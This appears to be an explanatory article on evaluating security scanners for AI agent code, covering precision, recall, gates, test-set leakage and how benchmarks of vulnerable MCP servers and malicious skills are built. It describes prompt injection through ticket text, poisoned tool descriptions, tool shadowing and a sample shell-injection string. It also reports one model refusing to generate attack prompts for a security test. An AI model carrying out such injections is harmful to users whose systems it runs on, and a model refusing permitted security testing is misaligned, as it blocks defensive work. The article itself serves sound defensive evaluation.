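# Measuring the precision and recall of security scanners for AI agent code, and keeping the test data clean

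## Agent security scanners and the measures used to judge them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, reading files or calling web services, and ordinary software carries them out. Security scanners for agent code search that software for vulnerabilities and malicious content, usually before anyone installs or deploys it. Their makers mostly advertise precision, the share of reported items that are truly dangerous, and recall, the share of truly dangerous items that the scanner reports. Both depend heavily on the test data, especially on whether the scanner's developers had already worked with that data.

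### What an agent codebase contains

An agent codebase is the code, prompts, tool definitions and configuration that turn a language model into an agent. It includes MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. It also includes agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with scripts. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) also includes hooks (code that runs at fixed moments in the agent's work) and subagent definitions.

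A small invented example, an assistant that helps engineers read server logs, has room for three different problems:

```python
@tool
def count_lines(path: str) -> str:
    return subprocess.run(f"wc -l {path}", shell=True,
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

system_prompt = f"You help engineers read logs. Ticket: {ticket_text}"
```

```json
{"mcpServers": {"filesystem": {"command": "npx",
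  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/"]}}}
```

The `@tool` marker makes the function available to the model, which fills in `path`. Suppose the model has read a ticket that contains the text `app.log; rm -r reports`. If it passes that string as a file name, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command and runs `rm -r reports` as the next. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of mistake in bytebot, a computer-use agent with about 11,000 GitHub stars. One of bytebot's tools pasted a file path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path gave an attacker full control inside the container.

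The prompt has a different weakness. It places the ticket inside the system instructions, so whoever writes the ticket can also write instructions to the model.

The configuration file starts a ready-made server and gives it access to `/`, the whole disk. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses nearly the same file but lists only the Desktop and Downloads folders, and warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions. Neither file specifies a version of the package, so a later installation may fetch different code. Kapner and colleagues found such unpinned declarations in 260 of the 2,660 agent setups they collected from GitHub.

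Scanners built for ordinary software catch only some of the security problems in AI agents. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) opens with an example in which two general-purpose code scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, catch the unsafe call in a tool function but miss the problems in the prompt and the configuration.

### Vulnerable, malicious and benign

Evaluations often mix three conditions that call for different tests.

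Vulnerable code contains a mistake that someone else can exploit, as the log tool above does. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gathered 53 real, reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers.

Attackers write malicious code themselves, so it need not contain any programming errors. For example, ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* includes a skill that was disguised as a command-line wallet for the Solana cryptocurrency and led users to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

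Benign code is neither vulnerable nor malicious, however powerful it may be. Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary shell commands, because users expect it to do so. The same `subprocess.run` call can therefore appear in a vulnerable log reader, a malicious skill that steals keys, and a benign coding assistant. The coding assistant is a hard negative, meaning a benign item that resembles a dangerous one. Configuration is even harder to classify, because whoever wrote the file may have wanted the agent to read the whole disk. Kapner and colleagues state that they do not assume a broad permission grant is accidental.

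ramimac.me's figures show how much the distinction matters. The benchmark took the five skills that each of eight scanners ranked as most dangerous, 40 results in all, and had an AI agent investigate each. The agent found none malicious. It classed 31 as "benign true positives", meaning that the suspicious pattern was present but had a legitimate purpose. Many of these skills were security tools full of attack signatures. The scanners were therefore right in 31 of 40 cases, or 78% (own arithmetic), if judged on whether the pattern occurs, but in none if judged on whether the skill is malicious. An AI agent's labels are weak evidence about any particular skill, and the scanners ran without their language-model components, so the figures illustrate the problem but should not be used to rank the scanners.

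### How scanners reach a verdict

The simplest scanners apply pattern rules. A rule describes a suspicious piece of text, such as a download piped straight into a shell. Each match produces a finding, which is a single report that something at a given place is dangerous. Rules are fast and easy to read, but they have little access to context. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran collections of YARA rules, a common format for malware signatures, over 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The benign skills drew 106 alerts on average and the malicious ones 60.

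Taint analysis follows data through the program. According to Semgrep's documentation, untrusted data enters at a source, and the analysis reports a finding if the data reaches a dangerous function (the sink) without a check or transformation that makes it safe (the sanitizer). In the log tool, `path` is the source and `subprocess.run` is the sink. Python's `shlex.quote`, which makes a string safe for the shell, would be a sanitizer. According to the CodeQL documentation, local analysis stays within one function, while global analysis covers the whole program and takes more time. The scanner that Zhang and colleagues built does only local analysis.

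That scanner also gives an example of a filter, meaning a rule, threshold or model that suppresses findings thought to be false. A finding inside a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90, a sanitizer multiplies this by 0.20, and the scanner suppresses anything below 0.30. The scanner therefore reports the finding about the log tool when there is no quoting, but quoting acts as a sanitizer and lowers the confidence to 0.18, so the finding is suppressed (own calculation, leaving out the scanner's other adjustments).

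A third kind of scanner uses a language model to judge the material. This helps with attacks written in plain English, which have no dangerous function call to match. But a model given only a description can only infer what the code behind it does. Sun and colleagues tested Cisco's MCP Scanner with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It flagged 32 of 130 benign servers because powerful tools sounded unsafe, and missed 95 of 130 vulnerable ones because the flaws were in code that GPT-5.4 was not given. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports higher false-alarm rates for skills, with scanners based on language models or agents flagging between 43% and 54% of the benign skills in one benchmark.

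The remaining approach is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what happens. Sun and colleagues combine this with taint analysis. Their system finds a path from source to sink, then generates prompts until an agent calls the right tool with a harmful argument, while code monitors the sink. It confirmed 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers and flagged none of the benign ones. This test favors the system, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130. Even if all ten misses were among the 63 servers known from public vulnerability records, it still found 53 of those, or 84% (own arithmetic).

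Running the code can settle questions that reading it leaves open. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTLENS* that an attacker may be unable to reach a weakness, or that one of the agent's own safeguards may block the attack. Running the code can also make up for gaps in a parser. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis (reading code without running it) caught none of seven vulnerable JavaScript servers, while a sandbox run caught all seven. But a sandbox records only what happens during the run. Truong-Le and colleagues allow each attempt 300 seconds and warn that a skill that does nothing harmful in that time may still be malicious.

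Many products combine these methods. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* offers pattern rules, dataflow analysis, an optional language-model judge and another model that filters out false positives. Truong-Le and colleagues measured the effect of combining methods in their own system. A language model that read only the skill caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. When it was also given static-analysis findings and sandbox records, it caught 68 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five benign ones.

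Whatever their method, scanners usually output a list of findings, and somebody has to choose the cut-off, or gate, at which that list counts as a positive verdict. Cisco's `is_safe` verdict means only that the scanner made no finding of high or critical severity. Truong-Le and colleagues instead counted a skill as flagged by the default Cisco scanner after one alert, and by the YARA rules after eleven. Moving the gate changes every score described below, even if the scanner stays the same.

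### The four counts and the measures built on them

Take 100 invented skills, 20 of them malicious. A scanner flags 28.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 16 malicious skills that the scanner flagged are true positives (TP), and the 12 benign skills it flagged are false positives (FP), or false alarms. The 4 malicious skills it missed are false negatives (FN), and the 68 benign skills it correctly passed are true negatives (TN). The same terms apply to a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities, with "vulnerable" in place of "malicious".

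| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16/28 = 57% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12/80 = 15% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 84/100 = 84% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32/48 = 0.67 |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Both depend on the same 12 false alarms, but precision is measured against everything the scanner flagged and the false positive rate against everything benign. This scanner's false positive rate is only 15%, but 43% of its alarms are false, and that proportion would be even higher if malicious skills were rarer than one in five. Accuracy can also mislead, because a scanner that never flagged anything would score 80% here.

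F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. The general form, with P for precision and R for recall, is

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. For the table, F2 is 0.74 and F0.5 is 0.61. A team that screens skills before a human review might reasonably prefer F2, while a team whose scanner blocks every software release would care more about F0.5.

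F-measures don't count true negatives, so they can hide a useless scanner. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, which used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.727. The YARA rules and Cisco's scanner with its language model switched on both score 0.723 (own arithmetic from the published counts), so neither is better than that program on F1 alone. Their false positive rates, 82% and 67% respectively, show the problem clearly.

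Many evaluations cannot fill in all four cells. Zhang and colleagues count individual vulnerabilities, with 40 found, 2 missed and 6 false alarms, which gives a precision of 87% and a recall of 95%. They have no false positive rate because there is no natural count of the places in a program where a scanner correctly reported nothing. Their table also shows why the denominator is worth checking. For Bandit it lists 11 vulnerabilities found and 26 missed, a total of 37, but the benchmark has 42. The published recall of 29.7% is 11 out of 37; out of 42 it would be 26.2% (own arithmetic).

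Precision can be measured by reviewing only the items a scanner flags. Recall is harder to measure because someone also has to know what the scanner missed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) computes precision from 158 flagged skills on which two reviewers agreed. Of these, 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms, which gives 83% (own arithmetic). Every measure assumes that someone can tell which items are malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) found no reliable collection of labelled skills to compare against, so it treats scanner results as alerts, not labels.

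### Development set, holdout and leakage

A development set is labelled data that a scanner's makers may inspect and tune on. A holdout is labelled data kept from both the makers and the scanner until the scanner is frozen, meaning nobody changes it further. Truong-Le and colleagues split 700 skills this way, using 560 to refine rules, choose gates and calibrate the sandbox scores, then froze everything and tested on the other 140. They kept exact copies of a skill on the same side of the split. For the default Cisco scanner, for which they tuned only the number of alerts, recall was 95% on the development set and 91% on the holdout. With 80 malicious skills, a gap that small could easily be chance.

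Train-on-test leakage happens whenever information about the test items or their labels shapes the scanner being tested, even if no model is trained. If the makers of the invented scanner write a rule for each of the four malicious skills it missed and then rerun the test, recall rises from 80% to 100%. The rules may be sensible and may even catch other attacks, but the new score is no evidence of either, because the rules now contain information about the test items, as the weights of a model trained on them would. Moving the gate, rewording the instructions to a language-model judge or adding a filter after looking at the test results also causes leakage, and a filter tuned this way inflates precision.

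Rules can also fit a test collection too well without anyone looking up the answers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a skill scanner, SkillFortify, and tests it on its own benchmark of generated skills. The scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills, all by pattern matching, and flagged none of the 270 benign ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) then ran it on skills from a wider range of sources, where recall was 25% and the false positive rate 50%. Removing the test material related to SkillFortify's own benchmark lowered the macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for malicious skills and the F1 for benign ones) from 0.35 to 0.25. *MaliciousSkillBench* attributes the drop to overlapping sources and says it is not evidence of memorization. That seems right, since rules and test skills made by the same people will reflect the same ideas about what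 an attack looks like.

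## What counts as one correct detection

Two people can run the same scanner on the same code, get identical output and publish different scores. Each has to decide what to count, how closely a finding must match a known vulnerability, and how to treat duplicates, weak alerts and crashed runs. These decisions determine the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and therefore precision and recall.

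### The unit

An evaluation can count vulnerable lines, data flows from source to sink, files, skills, servers or whole repositories. Even the small units can give different totals for the same code. If one unchecked parameter reaches shell commands on three different lines, an evaluator who counts lines will count three vulnerabilities, while a developer who can fix them all with one check where the parameter enters the code may count only one.

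*VulnGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that search whole repositories, suggests how large the effect is. It has 408 vulnerability entries from 184 published security advisories, about two per advisory (own arithmetic). The best configuration scored 22.6% on advisory recall, but 15.2% and 11.6% on the benchmark's other two scores for the same task.

An invented example makes the difference easier to follow. A scanner searches six repositories that have ten vulnerabilities between them.

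| Repository | Vulnerabilities | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

This output supports at least three pairs of scores.

| What counts as a hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that matches a vulnerability | 6/11 = 55% | 6/10 = 60% |
| A vulnerable repository with any finding | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
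| A vulnerable repository with a correct finding | 1/3 = 33% | 1/4 = 25% |

The last two rows differ because of repository B. The scanner missed B's only vulnerability and raised three false alarms elsewhere. If any finding is enough, B still counts as a success.

Counting by repository also hides the volume of false alarms. With 50 false alarms in E instead of one, precision per finding would fall to 6/60, or 10%, but neither repository score would change. Counting by finding, however, can let one repository dominate the result. The README for Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, lists 292 findings in nine open-source projects, 155 of them in crewAI (own arithmetic). A precision figure pooled over those findings would mostly describe crewAI, whereas counting by repository would record all nine projects as flagged. The README also claims 80% precision on 18,899 skills from the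 ClawHub marketplace, without stating whether this is a percentage of findings or of flagged skills.

The best unit for counting detections depends on how people use the result. A marketplace accepts or removes a whole skill, so it needs a score per skill. A developer fixing code needs to know where the problem is, so a correct verdict on the whole repository is of little help.

An evaluator also has to decide how to count duplicate findings. Suppose three of the scanner's rules fire on the same vulnerability in repository A, which adds two findings to the original 11. Precision is 6/11 (55%) if the evaluator merges the three findings, 8/13 (62%) if all three count as correct, and 6/13 (46%) if one counts as correct and the other two as errors. Agent Audit merges the findings of two overlapping prompt-injection rules if they fall on the same line.

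### Matching a finding to a known vulnerability

If the unit is a vulnerability, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether a finding refers to it. Zhang and colleagues compare the line number and the end of the file path for their benchmark, Agent-Vuln-Bench. Using only the end of the path is practical because scanners may print different parent folders for the same file. But the rule as they describe it does not include the type of vulnerability, so a warning about a leaked password could count as detecting a shell injection on the same line.

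Line numbers also work poorly for configuration files. The sample report in Agent Audit's README places an exposed API key at line 1 of `mcp_config.json`. If a scanner reports every problem in such a file at line 1, its findings all have the same path and line, even when the problems differ.

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, describe a more detailed rule. Their benchmark uses 26 Python web applications that were built to be vulnerable, for teaching and hacking contests. It therefore does not test agent code, but it documents its scoring unusually well. A finding has to meet three conditions:

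- It names the same file as the label.
- It points to a line no more than ten lines from the labelled range.
- It gives a type of vulnerability that the label accepts.

The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software mistakes. Where scanners could reasonably classify the same mistake differently, any of several CWE numbers counts as correct. The benchmark has 676 labelled vulnerabilities and 120 traps, or hard negatives, such as a database query that looks like SQL injection but is safe because the library handles the input correctly.

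The ten-line margin helps scanners that point to a neighboring statement, but it is wide for code with this many vulnerabilities. The 26 applications have about 20,000 lines in total. Each vulnerability has a window of at least 21 lines, so if no windows overlapped, they would cover about 14,200 lines, or 71% of the code (own arithmetic). Many windows must overlap, but a finding in a random place would still often land near some vulnerability. The condition on type is the main safeguard against counting these accidental matches.

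Two other rules favor the scanner. If a finding could match either a real vulnerability or a trap, Pellew and Raza count it as a match for the real vulnerability. They also let a finding list several locations. Such a finding counts as a true positive for every vulnerability it matches, but as only one false positive if it matches none.

A stricter rule counts every finding that matches no label as a false positive. The effect is large for Kolega.Dev, a commercial scanner that Pellew and Raza developed themselves. Its recall of 0.809 and precision of 0.388 imply about 547 hits and 863 false positives. At most 120 of these false positives can be traps, so more than 740 match no label (own arithmetic). Some could be real vulnerabilities that the labelers missed, and only a review of the individual findings would show how many.

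### Agent-Vuln-Bench, count by count

Agent-Vuln-Bench is small enough to check by hand, with 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities involve injection or code execution, 9 involve MCP configuration and components, and 14 involve data or authentication. Some samples reproduce publicly reported vulnerabilities, and others follow patterns found in production code. Zhang and colleagues made both the benchmark and Agent Audit, the scanner it was published with.

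| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Published recall | Recall out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% | 26.2% |

As the previous section mentioned, Bandit's row adds up to 37 vulnerabilities instead of 42. A likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues carried the row over from an older, smaller version of the benchmark, although they updated Semgrep's. The project's website, Agent Audit's *Security linting for AI agents*, reports 94.6% recall and 87.5% precision on the older version's 19 samples, which fits 35 hits out of 37 vulnerabilities and five false alarms (own arithmetic). The site also lists the same 29.7% recall for Bandit as the later table. A bar chart in the conference version supports this inference, since it shows Bandit with 57.9% recall on injection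 vulnerabilities, which is 11 out of the new total of 19.

The chart also conflicts with another row of the published table, which lists 30 vulnerabilities that only Agent Audit found and one that only Bandit found. All of Bandit's hits were injection vulnerabilities, and Agent Audit found every one of those. So Bandit cannot have had an exclusive hit, and Agent Audit can have had at most 28 (own arithmetic). Neither mistake changes the main result, since Agent Audit still found far more than its rivals.

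The way the benchmark grew is a bigger concern. Between the two versions, Agent Audit's hits rose from 35 to 40, while Semgrep stayed at 10 and Bandit at 11. Agent Audit also went from 49 rules to 57. The new rules appear to include checks for poisoned tool descriptions, servers that change after approval, and tool shadowing, in which one MCP server registers a tool under the same name as another server's. The larger benchmark has three more samples than the smaller one, and three of its samples test these same attacks. Those are probably the added samples. If so, the benchmark grew to match the scanner's new abilities, and a perfect score on the added samples is unsurprising.

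Both of Agent Audit's misses were in one sample of TypeScript and Markdown, outside the Python code it mainly targets. One was a credential in a Markdown file. Detecting the other required a rule that Zhang and colleagues had not yet implemented.

All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from checks of MCP configuration. It also found all ten MCP configuration vulnerabilities, so its precision in that category was 10 out of 16, or 63%. Outside that category, it had 30 hits and no false alarms (own arithmetic). The overall precision of 87% describes neither part well, and a team that mainly checks configuration files is likely to see precision closer to 63%.

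This also helps explain why Semgrep and Bandit had perfect precision. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither tool can analyze MCP configuration, so neither had much chance to produce the false positives that Agent Audit did. On the rest of the benchmark, all three scanners had 100% precision, and Agent Audit found roughly three times as many vulnerabilities as either of the others.

The rivals' 100% precision means that none of their counted findings on these samples was wrong. With only ten and eleven findings, it is weak evidence of their precision elsewhere. If findings were independent, a scanner that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten right in a row about 6% of the time (own arithmetic).

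Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect precision to how little the rivals detect. But a scanner can detect little and still raise many false alarms. On RealVuln, Semgrep found only 17.5% of the vulnerabilities, and just 20.5% of its findings were correct.

### One scanner at two gates

Agent Audit has separate severity settings for displaying a finding and for stopping a software release. It also sorts findings by confidence, with the top tier starting at 0.92 and the second at 0.60. The finding about the log tool in the previous section has a confidence of 0.90, so it would be a hit if an evaluation counted both tiers but a miss if it counted only the top one (own calculation, leaving out the scanner's other adjustments).

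Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *MaliciousSkillBench*) and Truong-Le and colleagues each studied Cisco's Skill Scanner with its language model switched off, and reached almost opposite results.

| | Wang and colleagues | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A finding of high or critical severity | At least one alert, a threshold tuned on development data |
| Input | The main instruction file only | The skill, including its other files |
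| Test skills | 839 malicious, 545 benign | 80 malicious, 60 benign |
| Recall | 2.5% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 55% |

In the first study, the scanner appears to miss almost everything and raise very few alerts, while in the second it catches nearly everything but also flags more than half of the benign skills.

The gate clearly affects both recall and the false positive rate. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, the median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills. Their published quartiles imply that if the gate had required two alerts instead of one, recall would have dropped from 91% to less than 50%, and the false positive rate from 55% to less than 25% (own arithmetic). When Wang and colleagues loosened their gate to include findings of medium severity, recall on their full collection of 9,740 skills rose from 6.4% to 12.7%, and the false positive rate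 from 0.8% to 2.5%. That recall is still far below 91%, but they did not report results for a gate at which any finding was enough.

The input could explain much of what remains. Wang and colleagues gave every scanner the same input, which was only the main instruction file. Cisco's scanner can also analyze scripts and follow data through them, but it can't find an attack in a script it wasn't given.

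The skills also differed. With the same gate and the same kind of input, recall was 6.4% on Wang and colleagues' full collection but 2.5% on the three sources they kept for testing. The two studies also used different versions of the scanner, and Wang and colleagues ran their version with an older YARA library than it officially requires.

The published data are not enough to separate these causes. Doing so would require running one version of the scanner on a single collection, with and without the accompanying files, at both gates. Until someone does this, anyone who quotes either result as the recall of Cisco's scanner should also state the conditions under which it was measured.

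Gates can also distort comparisons within a study. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched on the scanner's language model, recall fell from 91% to 85% and false alarms rose from 33 to 40. But they judged this version by Cisco's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, and the default version by the number of alerts. One malicious skill, emotion-bird, passed as safe even though the scanner had reported several medium-severity findings. At a gate of one alert, it would have counted as a hit. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from the change of gate rather than from the language model.

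### Crashes and unfinished scans

A scanner that crashes gives no verdict, so the evaluator must decide how to count the crash. Counting it as "benign" adds a miss if the item was malicious but a correct answer if it was harmless, which can make a scanner that often crashes on benign code look better than it is. Wang and colleagues record a crash as an abstention, leave it out of precision and recall, and separately report the share of skills each scanner completed. The choice hardly affects their results, because only three of 29,220 scans failed. Cisco's scanner produced no result for one file of about 21 MB, and two scanners failed on a file with invalid text encoding. An attacker could create either kind of file deliberately, so a real installation should not treat a crash as a pass.

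Crashes matter much more in RealVuln. Pellew and Raza calculate scores in two ways. The lenient method skips any repository for which the scanner produced no output. The strict method, which they use for their headline results, counts every vulnerability in that repository as missed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19 of the 26 repositories and had a strict recall of 45.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 23 and had a strict recall of 49.8%. If every repository had the same number of vulnerabilities, recall on the completed repositories would be about 62% for Opus and 56% for Sonnet (own arithmetic), putting Opus ahead. The strict figure is more useful to someone who needs every repository scanned, while the lenient one is a better measure of what the model can find when it finishes.

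The strict method affects only recall. An unfinished scan adds no false alarms, so a scanner can keep high precision however often it fails. Pellew and Raza also used another model, GPT-5, to try to repair badly formatted output before discarding it, so their scores for language models reflect some help that a user might not have.

### Why RealVuln ranks by F3

With the counts settled, a benchmark that wants a single ranking still has to decide how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm. Pellew and Raza use F3, the F-measure with β = 3. Written in terms of the counts, it is

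F<sub>3</sub> = 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP)

so each missed vulnerability weighs as much as nine false alarms. They argue that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while the cost of a false alarm is usually a few minutes of an analyst's time. They accept that equal weights may suit scans during development, where developers stop trusting a noisy tool.

The choice changes the winner.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 |
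|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 0.388 | 0.809 | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.785 | 0.498 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 |

Kolega.Dev ranks first under F3 but sixth under F1. It ties with Sonnet at a β of about 1.3, where one miss counts as much as 1.7 false alarms (own arithmetic). On these figures, Kolega.Dev is the better choice for anyone who gives misses more weight than that, so its lead over Sonnet does not depend on F3's nine-to-one weighting. Kolega.Dev found about 210 more vulnerabilities than Sonnet and raised about 770 more false alarms. Many teams would accept between three and four extra false alarms for each extra vulnerability (own arithmetic).

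Still, Pellew and Raza do not derive the number nine from measured costs, and their own product ranks first by a wide margin on the measure they recommend. They disclose this interest, publish their labels and scoring code, and report F1 and F2 alongside F3 so readers can apply other weights. Their claim that specialized scanners lead general-purpose language models under every weighting is harder to defend, because their F1 column ranks five general-purpose models above Kolega.Dev.

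F3 also depends on the unit. In RealVuln, a scanner that reported every line would produce thousands of false positives and score badly. When the unit is a whole skill, there can be no more false positives than benign skills. The previous section gave the F1 score of a program that flags everything on Truong-Le and colleagues' test. On F3, that program would score higher than their full system, 0.93 against 0.86 (own calculation).

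## Building the collection of vulnerable and malicious code

To measure recall, an evaluator needs a list of everything the scanner should have found. The list can come from public vulnerability reports, deliberately vulnerable programs, attacks written for the test, malware caught in marketplaces, or the scanner's own earlier findings. Each source leaves out some kinds of vulnerability or attack. If the scanner tends to miss those kinds, its measured recall will be too high.

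### Disclosed vulnerabilities

The most convincing test cases are vulnerabilities found in real software and reported publicly. Many have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue. The current version of the software usually includes the fix, so the evaluator has to go back to a commit from before it. If the scanner runs the code, the evaluator also has to get the old version running, which may require dependencies from the same period.

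It helps to scan the repaired version too, because a scanner that reports the same finding before and after the repair has probably reacted to something other than the vulnerability. But some repairs don't work, so a finding in repaired code may be correct. For example, Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown, had a flaw that let an attacker make it fetch pages from a private network. A contributor added a check to block private addresses. According to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a user then pointed out that attackers could still get around it.

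Few of these cases are available. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 CVE records that matched a search for MCP up to February 2026. Most were about other things with the same initials, such as chip packaging and Linux drivers. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 vulnerabilities, 11 of them in MCP servers and the rest in clients and development kits. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* describes a similar search that month, which returned 116 records. That team counted 35 vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers, about three times the 11 found in the first study. The two searches returned almost the same number of records, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team chose to include.

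*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses several advisory databases and security reports to compile 32 vulnerabilities in 24 servers, four of them in a single server for working with Git (own count). Its scanner, MCP-BiFlow, found 30 of the 32, a recall of 94%. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true recall anywhere from roughly 80% to 98% (own calculation). There is also some doubt about the 30, because the text lists two misses, but the results table marks one of them as found and a vulnerability in an Xcode server as missed instead. If all three were misses, recall would be 29 out of 32, or 91% (own arithmetic).

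Disclosed vulnerabilities also tend to be serious and of familiar types. Of the 24 in the study by He and colleagues, 21 were rated high or critical in severity, and 16 were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (a file path that leads outside its intended folder). In the larger collection of 53 vulnerabilities mentioned in the first section, 81% were the kind that taint analysis looks for. A test on disclosed vulnerabilities therefore suits scanners that use taint analysis, but reveals little about how well a scanner checks prompts or permission settings.

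These collections include only vulnerabilities that somebody noticed. Those that are hard for both people and tools to find are mostly missing, so a scanner's recall on disclosed vulnerabilities is likely to be higher than its recall on all vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerabilities that the scanner found itself

When there are too few public vulnerability reports, scanner developers sometimes add vulnerabilities that their own tool discovered. VIPER-MCP, the system by Sun and colleagues, had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers in its test. Its recall was 92% overall, but if all ten misses were among the other 63 servers, its recall on those was only 84%, as calculated in the first section.

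That 84% is probably the actual figure, not only a worst case. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of vulnerability that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection and code injection. It covers only command injection, path traversal, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. Every vulnerability on VIPER-MCP's published list of discoveries belongs to one of these three types, so if that explanation holds for all ten misses, none of them can be among the 67.

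It would also follow that VIPER-MCP missed no server whose known vulnerability was of a type it covers. The 84% would mostly measure the share of public reports that were about those three types. The same scanner would score lower on a collection with more SQL injection.

Even 84% is generous as an estimate for MCP servers in general:

- Sun and colleagues left out vulnerabilities in programming languages that VIPER-MCP doesn't support. They estimate that the supported languages cover 83.7% of the MCP ecosystem. If vulnerabilities are equally common in the rest, recall across all languages would be about 70% (own arithmetic).
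- All 63 servers ran successfully in the test environment. In practice, some servers need outside services that aren't available during a scan.
- A server counted as a hit if VIPER-MCP triggered at least one vulnerability in it. This need not be the one in the public record.

The result also depends on the language model that writes and refines the attack prompts. VIPER-MCP used GPT-5.4 both to discover its 67 cases and to find them again in the test. Sun and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of five other models, and the best one confirmed only 88 of the 130 servers, or 68% (own arithmetic). When Claude Haiku 4.5 generated and judged the attacks, VIPER-MCP confirmed at most two servers because the model kept refusing.

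The comparison with other scanners is even less reliable. MCPSafetyScanner, which uses several AI agents to probe a running server, detected 47 of the 130 servers, and Cisco's MCP Scanner detected 35. But 67 of the servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP could find and exploit their vulnerabilities, while none were included because another scanner had found something VIPER-MCP missed.

Sun and colleagues don't give separate results for the two groups of servers, so the size of this advantage is unknown. In the most extreme case, all 47 of MCPSafetyScanner's hits would be among the 63 independent servers, which would raise its recall there to 75% and shrink VIPER-MCP's lead from 56 percentage points to about ten (own arithmetic). MCPSafetyScanner probably had some hits among the other 67, so the real lead is probably larger.

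The test also contains only taint-style vulnerabilities, which puts Cisco's scanner at a disadvantage because it checks tool descriptions. It would have the advantage over VIPER-MCP on a collection of tools whose descriptions contain malicious instructions.

### Test cases that match the scanner's rules

A recall measurement can be circular even if someone else wrote the test cases. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that searches code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns linked to risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. Its developers tested it on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of tool descriptions poisoned with hidden instructions to the agent. The scanner detected 367 of them, or 75%.

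The developers also report a detection rate of 100% "when capability indicators are present", which leaves out the other 124 samples because they had no explicit indicators. The scanner searches for these indicators, and any keyword search finds all the texts that contain its keywords. The rate would stay at 100% however many attacks the keywords failed to cover, so only the 75% rate is informative about recall.

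Even the 75% is hard to interpret, because the most common detection was the ability to write files. Many harmless tools can do that, so many of these hits may have nothing to do with the hidden instructions. The scanner also rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk and 7.7% as medium, so recall would be about 8% for a team that acted only on findings of medium risk or above.

Deliberately vulnerable programs are another convenient source of test cases. Their creators know where the vulnerabilities are, and the programs are usually small and easy to run. But the mistakes tend to be textbook examples, without the layers of helper functions and partial checks that hide mistakes in real software. Pellew and Raza's benchmark in the previous section uses programs of this kind.

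For agent code, the Vulnerable MCP Servers Lab contains nine such servers. In the test described in the first section, mcp-sec-audit detected all seven JavaScript servers by running them in a sandbox. The risk scores cast doubt on that result, because five of the seven received the same score, 60.7, although their problems were very different. Two were open to prompt injection through outside content, one contained malicious tools, one imitated another server's name, and one used outdated packages.

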